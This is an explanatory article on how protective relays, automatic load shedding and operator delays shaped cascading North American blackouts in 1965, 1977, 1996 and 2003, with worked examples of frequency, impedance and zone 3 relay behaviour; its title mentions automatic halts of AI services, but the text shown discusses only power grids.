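# Cascading automatic trips in large power blackouts, and what they imply for automatic halts of AI services

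## How a power grid stays in balance and what protective relays do

A power grid contains thousands of automatic devices that disconnect lines, generators and customers before abnormal current, voltage or frequency can damage equipment. Each device protects its own part of the grid, but if many of them act within a few minutes, they can black out a whole region, even when each one works as its owner set it.

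The best-known cases are the blackouts of November 1965 and August 2003. A backup relay at Niagara with a limit of about 375 megawatts (MW) set off the first, which spread to New York City and much of the Northeast. In the second, relays disconnected an overloaded Ohio line, Sammis-Star, that had no short circuit. The Federal Power Commission, then the US regulator of interstate electricity, published the official report on the first blackout in 1965. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force covered the second in its *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004). Both reports explain the grid physics needed to understand how such failures spread.

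### Balance and frequency

A grid links generators to customers through a mesh of high-voltage lines. Engineers call the customers' combined demand "load". North America has three main grids: one for the eastern two-thirds of the continent, one for the west and one for most of Texas. Only a few small direct-current ties join them. Inside each grid, generators have to produce electricity at the instant customers use it. Dispatchers schedule power stations against forecast demand, typically hour by hour, and automatic controls correct the remaining difference. Batteries now store some electricity, but they too have to deliver it when it is needed.

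The frequency of the grid shows whether supply and load match. Alternating current completes 60 cycles a second (60 hertz, or Hz) in North America and 50 in Europe. This frequency depends on the speed of the generators, whose heavy rotors turn in step with one another. When customers draw more power than the turbines deliver, the difference comes from the energy of the spinning rotors, so they slow down and the frequency falls across the whole grid. When the turbines deliver too much, the rotors speed up and the frequency rises.

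The speed of the initial fall depends on how much energy the rotors hold. Engineers express this as the inertia constant *H*: the number of seconds for which the rotors' energy alone could supply the full rated power of the machines. If *S* is that rated power (the size of the system), the stored energy is *HS*, and a power deficit *ΔP* drains a fraction *ΔP/HS* of it every second. The energy of a rotating body varies with the square of its speed, so a 2% loss of energy costs only about 1% of speed, and this is where the factor of two in the formula comes from. With *f*₀ as the nominal frequency, the initial rate of change is

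$$\frac{df}{dt} = -\frac{f_0\,\Delta P}{2HS}$$

In a 60 Hz grid with a 10% power deficit and an inertia constant of 4 seconds, the frequency starts to fall at 60 × 0.10 / (2 × 4) = 0.75 Hz per second. Without intervention, it would reach 58.5 Hz in two seconds, too quickly for a human operator to diagnose the fault and respond.

Real disturbances give similar figures. ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission operators, reviewed serious events on the continental grid and associated a 20% imbalance with frequency changes of 0.5 to 1 Hz per second. At 50 Hz, the formula gives that range for inertia constants between 5 and 10 seconds, so the worked example is somewhat harsher than those events. The formula applies only to the first moments, because speed governors on other turbines soon admit more steam or water, and motors draw a little less power as they slow. Steam plants respond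 with a lag because, as the Federal Power Commission pointed out, they need time to burn more fuel and raise more steam.

A large grid has an advantage here because the same loss is a smaller fraction of *S*. In January 1964, windblown sheet metal short-circuited a substation at a power plant of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power producer. The system lost 1,250 MW at once, but the frequency dropped by only 0.05 Hz.

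When inertia is low, frequency changes faster after a generator trips. This has become a more pressing problem with wind and solar plants, which mostly connect through electronics and add no rotor turning in step with the grid. *2025 requirements for minimum inertia in the nordic power system*, by the Finnish grid operator Fingrid, describes how frequency responds to the same generator trip at high and at low inertia. It also describes a way to shrink the power deficit that a trip causes. When the Olkiluoto 3 nuclear reactor disconnects, an automatic scheme cuts off 300 MW of load with it, so the grid has to cover at most 1,300 MW instead of 1,600 MW. Load shedding applies the same idea more widely by deliberately cutting off some customers to keep the rest supplied. Automatic load shedding in stages became more widespread among utilities after 1965.

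### Lines, voltage and damage

Power flowing through a grid divides among all the connected paths in inverse proportion to their impedance, the opposition a path offers to alternating current. When a line drops out, the power it carried therefore moves at once to the remaining lines. Devices that steer the flow exist, but in 2004 they were too expensive for general use, and operators limited the flow on a line mainly by changing how much each generator produced.

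Suppose five identical lines share 1,000 MW, at 200 MW each. If one disconnects, the other four carry 250 MW each. Losing a second line raises the load to 333 MW each, and losing a third raises it to 500 MW, so each loss causes a larger percentage increase than the one before (25%, 33%, then 50%). If each line has a relay that trips it at 240 MW, losing any one line takes out the other four, even though the wires might be able to carry 400 MW each. This is the simplest form of a cascade, a sequence in which each trip raises the stress that causes the next.

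Planners use the N-1 criterion, which requires the grid to stay within its limits after losing any single important line or generator. Strong grids can survive much larger losses. On 11 April 1965, tornadoes in Indiana and Ohio took out 28 of the American Electric Power system's high-voltage lines, and the Federal Power Commission recorded no loss of load or generation beyond the storm area. But if enough lines trip in the wrong places, part of the grid can separate from the rest as an island, which then has to balance its own generation and load.

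Keeping voltage steady requires a separate balance between the supply and use of reactive power. Motors, transformers and power lines create magnetic fields, which draw energy from the grid and return it twice in every cycle of alternating current. Reactive power measures this exchange. It does no net work, but the current that carries it uses some of the lines' capacity. Generators and capacitor banks (equipment that stores and releases electric charge) supply reactive power, and voltage sags where they supply too little.

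Frequency is nearly the same everywhere in a connected grid, but voltage can be low in one city and normal in the next because reactive power is hard to send over long distances. A voltage drop also tends to worsen itself, because many kinds of load draw more current at low voltage to get the same power, and the higher current makes the lines absorb more reactive power. Below a certain point the voltage collapses uncontrollably, and relays then shed load or trip generators to prevent damage.

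The damage is real, and each quantity does its own kind:

| Condition | What happens if the equipment stays connected |
|---|---|
| Short circuit | Very high currents can destroy lines and transformers |
| Overload | Conductors heat, stretch and sag, and may touch trees or other objects below |
| Low voltage | Motors suffer damage and electronic equipment fails |
| High voltage | Current breaks through insulation as an electric arc |
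| Frequency too high or too low | Vibration can damage the blades of steam turbines |
| Generators out of step with one another | Large power swings can damage the machines |

High frequency can seriously damage the blades of a steam turbine but is much less harmful to a hydroelectric unit, which is one reason relays at neighbouring power stations have different limits. Tripping early also helps restore power after a blackout, because it protects generators from damage. In 1965 power returned in between a few minutes and somewhat more than half a day, and in 2003 it returned within about four days in the worst-hit parts of the United States. Engineers could restart the generators that quickly because most of them were intact.

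### Relays, breakers and backup

A protective relay continuously measures current, voltage or frequency. When the measurement passes a set limit for a set time, the relay signals a circuit breaker, a heavy switch that opens and disconnects the equipment. This disconnection is called a trip, and the limit and time delay together are the relay's setting. For a short circuit, which engineers call a fault, the whole sequence can take less than a tenth of a second.

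A protection system includes the relay, the sensors that feed it, the communication links, the substation's battery-type power supply and the wiring to the breaker, according to *Reliability Fundamentals of System Protection* (2010) from NERC, which writes reliability standards for the North American grid. Any of these parts can fail, and so can the breaker. Breakers rarely fail, but an uncleared fault is so dangerous that utilities install backup relays to act if the primary relay or its breaker does not.

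NERC's *Transmission System Phase Backup Protection* (2011) compares local backup relays, which sit in the same substation as the primary relay, with remote backup relays in a distant one. Local backup is quicker and usually disconnects a smaller part of the grid, but a single cause may disable it together with the primary relay. Remote backup shares no components with the local relays and can catch a fault after several of them have failed. However, engineers have to delay it so that the local relays can act first, and set it sensitively enough to detect faults on the next line along. That sensitivity also makes it more likely to trip on heavy load, or on a power swing that would have settled by itself.

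The most common relay on transmission lines is the distance relay, also called an impedance relay. It divides the voltage at its end of the line by the current flowing into the line. During a solid short circuit, the voltage at the fault is close to zero, so the result is roughly the impedance of the wire between the relay and the fault, which increases with distance. If a whole line has an impedance of 50 ohms and the relay measures 25, the fault is about halfway along.

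A distance relay contains several elements, each with its own reach and delay. The reaches and delays below follow the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force, and the ohm values are invented to fit the 50-ohm line.

| Element | Reach | Delay before tripping | Example limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zone 1 | 80% of the line | None | 40 ohms |
| Zone 2 | The whole line and slightly beyond | Slight | 60 ohms |
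| Zone 3 | Well beyond the end of the line | Longer | 110 ohms |

Zone 1 stops short of the far end because a relay cannot measure precisely enough to distinguish a fault just inside the line from one just outside it. If lightning strikes close to the far end, the relay there trips immediately on its own zone 1. The relay at the near end trips after the short zone 2 delay, which isolates the line at both ends. Zone 3 is remote backup and should operate only when the relays or breakers of a neighbouring line have failed, not under ordinary emergency loading.

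Load can still bring a line inside zone 3. Suppose the voltage at the relay is normally 200,000 volts and the current 1,000 amperes. The quotient is 200 ohms, far outside every zone. After other lines trip, the current rises to 1,800 amperes and the voltage sags to 180,000 volts. The quotient falls to 100 ohms, below the zone 3 limit of 110. If it stays there for the length of the delay, the relay trips a line that has no fault. Distance relays also take account of the timing between voltage and current, which this example omits. That timing differs between ordinary load and a short circuit, but the heavy reactive flow typical of a grid in trouble narrows the difference.

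### Missed trips and unneeded trips

Engineers call a relay dependable if it trips when it should and secure if it does not trip when it should not, and changing a setting to improve one quality usually worsens the other. With the numbers above and the voltage at its normal level, a zone 3 limit of 110 ohms corresponds to a current of about 1,800 amperes. An engineer might raise the limit to 150 ohms to cover faults on a longer neighbouring line, but the relay would then trip at about 1,300 amperes. Similarly, a longer delay lets harmless swings pass and gives the primary relays more time, but it leaves a real fault on the grid for longer.

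Adding relays shifts the tradeoff between missed trips and unneeded trips but does not eliminate it. Suppose a relay misses 1% of the faults it should clear and trips on 1% of the occasions when it should not. With two independent relays, either of which can open the breaker, missed trips fall to 0.01% and unneeded trips rise to about 2%. If both relays must trip to open the breaker, missed trips rise to about 2% and unneeded trips fall to 0.01%. Using three relays and requiring any two to trip reduces both errors to about 0.03% but takes more equipment. These figures assume that the relays err independently, which is not true of relays that share a wrong setting.

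Engineers have good reason to fear missed trips more than unneeded ones. The *Indicator Dashbard Report Q4 2025* from WECC, which oversees reliability on the western North American grid, rates failures to trip and slow trips as the more severe errors, because the fault stays on the system and remote relays have to clear it. Six such errors occurred that quarter. Across all errors, the most frequent cause was incorrect settings, with 17 cases, followed by relay failures or malfunctions, with 11. Across North America, Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *NERC MISOPS* found that unneeded trips were by far the largest category of reported errors. This is roughly what one would expect, since the industry prefers to err on the side of tripping. On most days that preference does little harm, because a grid that meets the N-1 criterion can spare one line.

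The industry calls both errors misoperations. ReliabilityFirst, WECC's counterpart for part of the eastern grid, defines the annual misoperation rate in its *2024 Misoperation Performance and Improvement Opportunities* as the percentage of all protection-system operations that are misoperations. The western grid's rate was 4.3% in the last quarter of 2025, which WECC considered favourable. A low rate is reassuring about individual relays but much less informative about cascades, because a relay that trips at exactly its intended limit does not count as a misoperation, whatever its trip does to neighbouring lines.

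Coordination, as protection engineers usually use the term, has the same narrow focus. NERC describes it as making sure that only the relays assigned to a piece of equipment trip for a fault on that equipment, while relays elsewhere delay long enough for those to act first. A separate requirement, loadability, bars relays from tripping under loads that the grid should be able to survive, including temporary extreme ones. To meet it, an engineer needs to know how heavily each line might be loaded in the future, which can change years after the relay is set.

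## 1966 to 1996: automatic load shedding, and relays that tripped wrongly

Utilities in the Northeast formed the Northeast Power Coordinating Council in early 1966 in response to the 1965 blackout. By 1970, similar regional councils covered the contiguous United States. The councils' committees coordinated the members' planning and operations and studied reliability problems that crossed company boundaries. Utilities also came to rely on underfrequency load shedding, in which relays cut off blocks of customers when the grid's frequency falls to preset levels.

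### A staged scheme, step by step

*The Con Edison Power Failure of July 13 and 14, 1977* (1978) describes one such scheme in detail. It reports a staff inquiry by the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which had just replaced the Federal Power Commission. Consolidated Edison (Con Edison) supplied New York City and most of Westchester County. It belonged to the New York Power Pool, whose members had to be able to shed at least 25% of their load automatically and at least 50% by hand within ten minutes.

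Con Edison's relays shed load in four steps, at 59.3, 58.8, 58.3 and 57.8 Hz. On the night of the blackout, the first three steps covered 24% of the load and all four covered about 37%. The table below shows how these steps would work in an island whose generation falls 28% short of its load. It assumes that the first three steps cut 8% each and the fourth cuts 13%, and uses the 4.6-second inertia constant from FERC's simulation.

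| Frequency reaches | Load cut | Remaining deficit | Frequency then changes by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60.0 Hz (start) | none | 28% | −1.8 Hz per second |
| 59.3 Hz | 8% | 20% | −1.3 Hz per second |
| 58.8 Hz | 8% | 12% | −0.8 Hz per second |
| 58.3 Hz | 8% | 4% | −0.3 Hz per second |
| 57.8 Hz | 13% | 9% surplus | +0.6 Hz per second |

If the deficit were only 5%, the first step would cover it and the others would never act. In practice, a typical relay waits six cycles, a tenth of a second, before it acts, and at the initial rate the frequency drops another 0.18 Hz in that time. Demand also falls by itself as the frequency falls, by about 1.5% for every 1% drop in frequency in FERC's simulation, which reduces the deficit.

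Each step of load shedding reduces the power deficit that triggered it, whereas a line trip adds to the stress on other lines. Substations don't need to communicate with each other, because the frequency is nearly the same throughout the island, and no operator has to make a decision in the two or three seconds available.

However, the scheme responds only to frequency. A city that is short of generation can overload the few lines it imports power over while its frequency stays at 60 Hz, because the whole eastern grid is holding it there. The relays then do nothing until the last line trips, as happened in New York in 1977.

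### New York, 13 July 1977

At 8:35 that evening Con Edison's load was 6,091 MW, of which about 2,200 MW came from other utilities. Lightning struck the lines north of the city twice in the next 21 minutes. FERC's staff reconstructed what opened and whether it should have:

| Time (p.m.) | What opened | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| 8:37 | Two lines struck by lightning, and with them the Indian Point 3 nuclear unit (883 MW) | Correct, given how the substation was laid out |
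| 8:37 | Tie to Ladentown, in the northwest (427 MW) | Faulty: design error in a backup relay circuit |
| 8:55 | Line from Buchanan, struck by lightning, which cut off the last tie to the northwest (1,044 MW) | Opened correctly and stayed open by design |
| 8:55 | Line from Pleasant Valley, in the north | Faulty: bent contact in a relay |
| 9:19 | Line feeding Pleasant Valley (1,202 MW) | Correct: short circuit, probably to a tree |
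| 9:19 | Transformer at Pleasant Valley (415 MW) | Correct: overload |
| 9:22 | Tie to Long Island (520 MW) | Long Island's operator opened it by hand |
| 9:29 | Tie to New Jersey (1,150 MW), then the last two lines | Overloaded transformer failed, and the lines tripped on the surge |

The backup circuit that operated at 8:37 was meant to open the far end of the Ladentown tie if a breaker at the near end stuck. The breakers worked, but the signal confirming this passed through a circuit with too long a delay, so the backup circuit responded as though they had stuck and locked the tie open. If the relays had operated normally, the tie would have returned to service in less than two seconds.

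The Buchanan line stayed open because a device blocked automatic reclosing whenever the voltages on the two sides of the breaker were more than 20 degrees out of phase. The device was meant to protect the Indian Point 2 nuclear unit from a power surge, but that unit was out of service that day with a failed pump seal.

After 8:55 the system was stable but badly overloaded. One line from the north carried 1,356 MW against a short-time emergency rating of 1,016 MW, and the New Jersey tie carried 907 MW against 717 MW. Con Edison's procedure gave the operator five minutes to reduce such overloads, and he had 23 minutes before the next line failed.

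The pool's senior dispatcher asked the operator several times to shed load, and at 9:09 ordered him to lower the voltage. FERC estimated that a 5% voltage reduction would cut demand by about 150 MW, and the overload was 1,200 MW. The operator did not know at first that the last tie to the northwest was open. The dispatcher apparently knew, and assumed that the operator did too. Even after he learned that the tie was open, at about 9:08, the operator spent much of the remaining time on the telephone describing the situation to his supervisor, who was at home. He proposed opening the overloaded northern line, which would have made matters worse, and the supervisor refused.

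The supervisor finally ordered load shedding at about 9:20. The operator tried almost four minutes later, but nothing happened. FERC concluded from the recorded calls that he had probably turned the master switch to the wrong position. Con Edison's operator had also been slow to cut off customers during the 1965 blackout, and after twelve years of reliability councils, one person still had to make this decision under stress.

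When the last lines tripped at 9:29, generation was 28.4% short of load. Load shedding then worked as intended. The relays cut 2,231 MW, and the frequency fell to between 57.4 and 57.9 Hz after about two seconds, then began to recover. But the city's long underground cables produce reactive power, and much of the load that normally absorbed it had been cut. Voltage rose to as much as 11.5% above normal in places, so the voltage regulator on the largest generator still running, Ravenswood 3, sharply reduced the current in the rotor's magnet winding (its excitation). The generator's loss-of-field relay, which protects against a failure of that current, then tripped the generator while it was carrying 844 MW.

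The relays had no more load to shed. Frequency fell to about 57.8 Hz, where generation and load briefly balanced. Over the next three and a half minutes the power stations' pumps and fans slowed down, which reduced output and lowered the frequency further. At about 54 Hz another large unit tripped, and by 9:36 the whole system was dead. More than 8 million people lost power for 5 to 25 hours. The generators shut down undamaged, although their operators had kept them running longer than the regional council required.

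In its own review, Con Edison conceded that it had been wrong to rely on automatic load shedding as a last line of defence. FERC's staff mainly blamed operating failures and management complacency, but they still recommended automatic load shedding, triggered by overloaded ties, as a backup to the operator. They also suggested relays that would trip a line after about five minutes above its emergency rating, partly because an operator who knows that the line is about to trip has a reason to act sooner.

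### The western grid, 2 and 3 July 1996

The western grid uses long lines to connect remote power stations to cities, and its planners expected it to break into islands in rare, severe disturbances. It did so on 2 July 1996. The Western Systems Coordinating Council, then the regional council, investigated, and the Bonneville Power Administration (2023), a federal power agency in the Northwest, later released the council's report in response to a public records request.

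At 2:24 p.m. a heavily loaded line from the Jim Bridger power station in Wyoming sagged close to a tree and short-circuited. Its relays tripped the line and cleared the fault in 50 milliseconds. Twenty milliseconds after that trip, a faulty timer in another relay tripped the parallel line, which had no fault. The station had now lost two of its three main outgoing lines, so an automatic scheme correctly disconnected two of its four generators, 1,040 MW in all. The council's investigators concluded that the disturbance should have ended there.

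About two seconds later, a zone 3 relay tripped a line in Oregon. A corroded connector inside the relay had cut off the voltage signal that normally keeps its trip contact open, so the contact was already closed. Only a separate detector, which responds only to high current, had kept the relay from tripping the line until then. Technicians had calibrated the relay on 9 March, less than four months earlier, and the investigators noted that routine maintenance would not find this kind of corrosion.

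A line from Montana to Idaho tripped about 20 seconds later. Its zone 3 relay had no defect and responded to heavy load at low voltage. Meanwhile, hydroelectric generators that were supporting the voltage tripped on their own excitation protection: three small units at C.J. Strike in Idaho (78 MW) and five at McNary on the Columbia River (310 MW). Voltage around Boise collapsed. Distance relays then opened the four lines into the city and the three large lines between Oregon and California, all within about three seconds.

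The grid split into five islands. In all, the disturbance cut off 11,850 MW of load and about 2.25 million customers, roughly a tenth of those in the region, but the islands fared very differently:

| Island | Load lost | Customers | Return of service |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, Arizona, New Mexico, southern Nevada | 4,484 MW | 1,183,000 | Over 90% of load within 30 minutes |
| Pacific Northwest, Montana, western Canada | 100 MW | 7,452 | Minutes to about an hour |
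| Utah, Colorado, Wyoming | 3,348 MW | 572,860 | Minutes to six hours |
| Southern Idaho | 3,368 MW | 425,000 | More than six hours for the last customers |
| Northern Nevada | 550 MW | 61,700 | Minutes to just over three hours |

Load shedding worked well in California. The island there had been importing power, and the relays cut off enough customers to restore the balance. Most of those customers had power again within half an hour. Southern Idaho went almost completely black because its problem was low voltage, and underfrequency relays do not respond to voltage. The council asked Idaho Power to consider automatic shedding on low voltage, which utilities around Puget Sound had installed in 1991 for 15% of their load.

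The Rocky Mountain states illustrate a weakness in the staged scheme itself. They shed about 3,000 MW while still connected to California and Arizona, then separated from both. Their island then had too much generation, the frequency rose to 61.1 Hz, and 2,000 MW of generators tripped. The frequency then fell to 59.3 Hz, and the relays and operators had to shed load again. Some generators had relays set to disconnect them after 180 seconds below 59.4 Hz, and the frequency stayed at 59.35 Hz for 120 seconds before recovering. The council found that utilities and independent power producers had not fully coordinated these generator settings with load shedding.

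The next afternoon the same line short-circuited to the same tree, and the same faulty relay tripped the parallel line. Crews had not yet found the tree, and engineers examining the recordings identified the relay too late to disable it. But operators had reduced power transfers after the first event, and a large generator in western Idaho was back in service. When plant operators cut the reactive output of their generators in response to alarms, Boise's voltage began to sag again, and Idaho Power's dispatchers shed load by hand. The disturbance stayed within Idaho, and nearly all customers had power again within an hour.

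### 10 August 1996

Five weeks later the western grid broke up again, on a day when power flows were high and several important lines were out for maintenance. At 3:42 p.m. a 500-kilovolt line between the Keeler and Allston substations in the Northwest sagged into a tree. A southwestern utility, whose system was disturbed a thousand miles away, told the House Natural Resources Committee that the line's power moved to weaker lines nearby and overloaded them.

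About five minutes later a relay failure tripped one of these lines, and another sagged into a tree. At almost the same moment, thirteen generators at McNary began to trip one after another because the protection malfunctioned on their exciters, the devices that supply the current that magnetises the rotor. The plant had been raising that current to hold up the voltage, so the trips removed this support when the grid most needed it. Dagle, an engineer who analysed the measurements, called the loss of the McNary units the critical factor. The power flow between north and south began to swing more and more widely, and 75 seconds after the McNary trips began, the lines joining the two regions separated.

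The grid split into four islands. Trudnowski (2026), an engineer who studies such oscillations, puts the lost load at 31 gigawatts. Other counts are nearer 28 gigawatts, with about 7.5 million customers losing power.

Five of McNary's units had already tripped on 2 July. Even before that, the US Army Corps of Engineers, which ran the plant, knew that a protective circuit there was sensitive to electrical noise at high excitation. The Corps was working on a correction with the manufacturer, but it didn't finish modifying thirteen units until 16 and 17 August, a week after the August blackout.

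### Hidden failures

In the mid-1990s, Arun Phadke of Virginia Tech, James Thorp of Cornell and their colleagues introduced the term "hidden failure" for the kind of defect that had tripped the lines in Wyoming and Oregon. A hidden failure is a lasting defect in a relay or its circuits that has no effect in normal service. When something else happens nearby, such as a fault on a neighbouring line, the defect makes the relay trip equipment that should have stayed connected. The corroded connector in Oregon fits this definition, as do the bent contact and the slow confirmation signal at Con Edison. The Montana line does not, because its relay acted as set, and neither do the McNary units, because engineers already knew about their defect.

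Hidden failures undermine the N-1 criterion, which assumes that losing one line rarely coincides with losing another. Independent faults on two parallel lines within 20 milliseconds would be extremely unlikely, but the defective relay in Wyoming tripped a second line that soon after the first on two consecutive days. Phadke and Thorp's group therefore mapped a "region of vulnerability" for each possible defect, the part of the grid where a fault would expose it. The larger that region, and the worse the consequences of the wrong trip, the more a utility gains by monitoring that relay. The group also proposed requiring trip signals from several relays before disconnecting a line when the grid is under stress. Later researchers included such defects in simulations of cascades.

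This group's papers also introduced most engineers to the claim that relays play a part in about 75% of major disturbances, sometimes given as "more than 70%". The figure comes from the disturbance reports that NERC collected for 1984 to 1988. It is the share of disturbances, of any size, in which relays were involved at some point in the sequence of events. Thorp and Phadke added that the relays had not necessarily started the event but had contributed to its spread.

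The figure does not mean that relays cause three quarters of blackouts, or that a wrong trip usually leads to one. Suppose a grid has 10,000 faults a year, of which 500 involve a wrong trip, and 20 major disturbances, of which 15 involve one. Relays are then involved in 75% of the major disturbances, yet 97% of the wrong trips do not lead to one. Wrong trips still look dangerous in this invented example, since a fault with one is over 50 times as likely to become a major disturbance as a fault without one. But that comparison requires data on ordinary faults, which a count of major disturbances leaves out.

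A faulty relay can contribute to a blackout without being the main cause. Relays tripped wrongly twice in the 1977 New York blackout, but FERC still held that timely load shedding by the operator would have prevented it. In July 1996, the same relay failed in the same way on two days. The first failure set off the loss of 11,850 MW. The second caused only a local outage, because power transfers were lower and the dispatchers shed load in time.

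## 2003: overloaded lines that relays read as short circuits

Line relays spread the blackout of 14 August 2003 from Ohio, making it the largest North America had experienced. The relays were in working order and acted within the settings their owners had chosen. In 1977 and 1996, by contrast, defects such as a bent contact and a corroded connector had tripped lines that should have stayed in service.

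NERC's *Technical Analysis of the August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004) estimates that 50 million people and more than 70,000 MW of load lost power. In *The August 2003 Blackout*, two MIT students, Kahl and Vasovski, quote the official US-Canadian inquiry's lower figure for the load, 61,800 MW.

### The hour before the cascade

The trouble began in the territory of FirstEnergy, a utility in northern Ohio. At 2:14 p.m. the software that raised alarms in its control room stopped working, and the operators did not realise it. Two servers failed later, and support staff restarted them by 3:08 without checking that the alarms had come back. The operators therefore missed the loss of three 345-kilovolt (kV) lines that supplied the Cleveland area:

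| Time (p.m.) | Line | Load when it tripped, as a share of its emergency rating |
|---|---|---|
| 3:05 | Harding-Chamberlin | 44% |
| 3:32 | Hanna-Juniper | 88% |
| 3:41 | Star-South Canton | 93% |

All three lines touched trees that FirstEnergy had allowed to grow too tall. A trimming crew working three spans away saw the contact on the Hanna-Juniper line. These trips were correct, because a line touching a tree has a short circuit. NERC noted that on a calm day, with properly cleared land, those three lines would have been extremely unlikely to trip at random within half an hour. The N-1 criterion gives little protection when a single cause, such as neglected trees, can take out several lines.

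The power moved to the weaker 138 kV lines in the same area, and sixteen of them failed in the next half hour, cutting off about 600 MW of load around Akron. One of these lines, Dale-West Canton, carried 160 to 180% of its normal rating for about 20 minutes before it sagged into a tree at 4:05:55. Two seconds later the Sammis-Star line tripped, which cut the last 345 kV path from southeastern to northern Ohio.

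### The Sammis-Star trip

Sammis-Star had no short circuit, and the grid around it was not swinging. Its zone 3 relay, the far-reaching backup element of a distance relay, tripped it because the current was high and the voltage low. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force put the line's current at 120% of its rating and the voltage at the Star substation at 90.8% of normal. A distance relay divides voltage by current, so compared with the line at rated load and normal voltage, the impedance it measured was

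$$\frac{Z}{Z_{\text{rated}}} = \frac{0.908}{1.20} \approx 0.76$$

The extra current alone would have lowered the impedance to 83% of its rated-load value, and the low voltage took it down to 76%.

FirstEnergy rated the line at 1,310 megavolt-amperes (MVA), a unit that counts reactive power as well as the power that does work. At 345 kV that rating corresponds to 345² / 1,310, or about 91 ohms, so the relay measured about 69 ohms when the line tripped. The 69-ohm figure assumes the voltage at Star. A relay at the Sammis end would have measured somewhat more, because Sammis is a power station and the voltage there is usually higher.

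These figures also give an estimate of the relay's actual reach, between 69 and about 83 ohms for the kind of load the line was carrying when it tripped. The upper limit comes from the period after 3:41, when the line was at about its full rating and the voltage at Star was near 91.7%, which gives about 83 ohms. The relay did not trip at that level in 24 minutes.

The reach is not a single number, because it depends on how far the current lags behind the voltage. In a common design of distance relay, the limit at a lag of *φ* degrees is

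$$Z_{\text{limit}}(\varphi) = Z_{\max}\cos(\theta - \varphi)$$

where *θ* is the lag during a short circuit on the line, typically around 85 degrees at high voltage, and *Z*max is the longest reach. Suppose that the longest reach is 110 ohms. Ordinary load with a lag of 10 degrees would then trip the relay only below about 28 ohms. If reactive power flow increases the lag to 30 degrees, the limit rises to 63 ohms. Reactive flow on Sammis-Star had grown to almost ten times its level earlier in the day. The impedance at the relay was therefore falling while the limit that would trip it was rising.

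The loss of Dale-West Canton pushed more power onto Sammis-Star, which tripped two seconds later. That fits the delay of one or two seconds typical of zone 3 relays. The Task Force concluded that the relay had operated as designed, and that it could no longer distinguish a very heavy load from a distant short circuit.

FirstEnergy and its neighbours used different ratings for the line, and the investigators could not establish when or why the ratings began to differ. The neighbours, including the grid operators that monitored the area, used a normal rating of 950 MVA and an emergency rating of 1,076 MVA. By those ratings, the line was at 165% of its normal limit and 146% of its emergency limit when it tripped. PJM, the grid operator for much of the mid-Atlantic region, had telephoned FirstEnergy at 3:56 to warn that Sammis-Star seemed to be above its emergency limit, but FirstEnergy could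 not confirm this.

### The 1,500 MW that nobody shed

The investigators simulated what would have happened if FirstEnergy had cut off 1,500 MW of customer demand around Cleveland and Akron before 4:05:57. The voltage at Star would have risen from 90.8% to 95.9%, and the load on Sammis-Star would have fallen from 120% to 101% of its rating. The Task Force concluded that the cut would have averted the blackout. The impedance measured by the relay would have risen from 69 to about 86 ohms, slightly above the level that had not tripped it since 3:41.

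That is about 2.5% of the 61,800 MW eventually lost. Acting earlier would have required shedding less load. In a simulation of the system just before 3:41, shedding 1,000 MW raised the voltage at Star to 96.6%. This might not have saved the Star-South Canton line, which had already touched a tree twice, but it would have kept Sammis-Star in service.

The finding is well supported for the immediate trip but less certain about what would have followed. The investigators used a standard method to calculate how load shedding changes voltage and line flows, and they checked their model against recorded data. But at 101% of FirstEnergy's rating, Sammis-Star would still have been carrying 123% of the emergency rating its neighbours used. If the neighbours' rating was right, the line could have heated and sagged until someone reduced the load further. Shedding 1,500 MW would certainly have given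 the operators more time, and whether the blackout happened would then have depended on how they used it.

FirstEnergy had no automatic scheme to shed the load and did not try to do it by hand. It could disconnect few customers by remote control, because its emergency plans dealt mainly with generation shortages, when staff go out and switch off groups of customers in rotation. Its operators were also unaware of the emergency for most of the hour. The shift supervisor told his manager at about 3:45 that it looked as if they were losing the system, but FirstEnergy never declared an emergency.

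Relays that shed load on low voltage could have acted without the operators. They typically start at 89 to 92% of normal voltage, after a delay of several seconds. The voltage at Star was 91.7% before 3:41, so relays set at 92% would have acted more than 20 minutes before Sammis-Star tripped. Relays set at 90% would not have acted in time, because the voltage was still 90.8%. The Task Force therefore said only that such relays "might have prevented" the cascade.

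The Cleveland area did have underfrequency relays, and they eventually cut about 1,750 MW, more than was needed to save Sammis-Star. But they began to act at 4:10:39, almost five minutes too late. As in New York in 1977, they could not respond while the rest of the eastern grid held the frequency up.

### Zone 3 trips in Ohio and Michigan

In 1965, when a backup relay at Niagara opened one of five parallel lines, the other four tripped within 2.5 seconds. The 2003 cascade started more slowly. For three minutes after the Sammis-Star line tripped, each further trip shifted power to other lines, and the flows settled again.

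At 4:08:59 a line between central Ohio and the north of the state tripped after short circuits combined with zone 3 relay action. Seven seconds later a zone 3 relay tripped the line from East Lima to Fostoria Central, where the voltage had dropped to 80%. Northern Ohio now drew its power through Michigan, and the flow from Michigan into FirstEnergy's territory jumped from 200 to 2,300 MW. Power stations in Ohio and Michigan lost about 940 MW of output in the next minute and a half.

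In the five minutes after the Sammis-Star line tripped, thirteen important lines tripped on zone 3 relays, or on zone 2 relays set to behave like them. Several were in Michigan, where the zone 2 relays reached beyond their own lines by more than 200% and had no intentional delay. The Task Force's simulation showed that the Michigan lines on the western and northern approaches to Detroit were not overloaded before they tripped. After the blackout, the utility that maintained some of these relays reduced their reach from 88 to 55 ohms. At normal voltage on a 345 kV line, and ignoring the lag between voltage and current, this raises the current needed for a trip from about 2,260 to 3,620 amperes.

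Without these trips, the lines might have stayed in service for another 20 or 30 minutes, until they sagged into something and short-circuited. The evidence is that the Dale-West Canton line stayed in service through about 20 minutes of severe overload. The grid was still stable after each loss until about 4:10:38. The investigators thought that 15 minutes to an hour of overload might have given someone time to recognise the problem and shed load. They concluded that the zone 2 and zone 3 relays did not cause the blackout but certainly expanded and accelerated it.

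The claim about speed is well supported, because the relays took seconds to trip lines that could have carried the load for minutes. It is harder to judge whether operators would have used the extra time. FirstEnergy's operators had not shed load in the hour before, and in 1977 Con Edison's operator had let 23 minutes pass. But by 4:05 FirstEnergy knew it was in trouble, and neighbouring control rooms had been calling it for some time.

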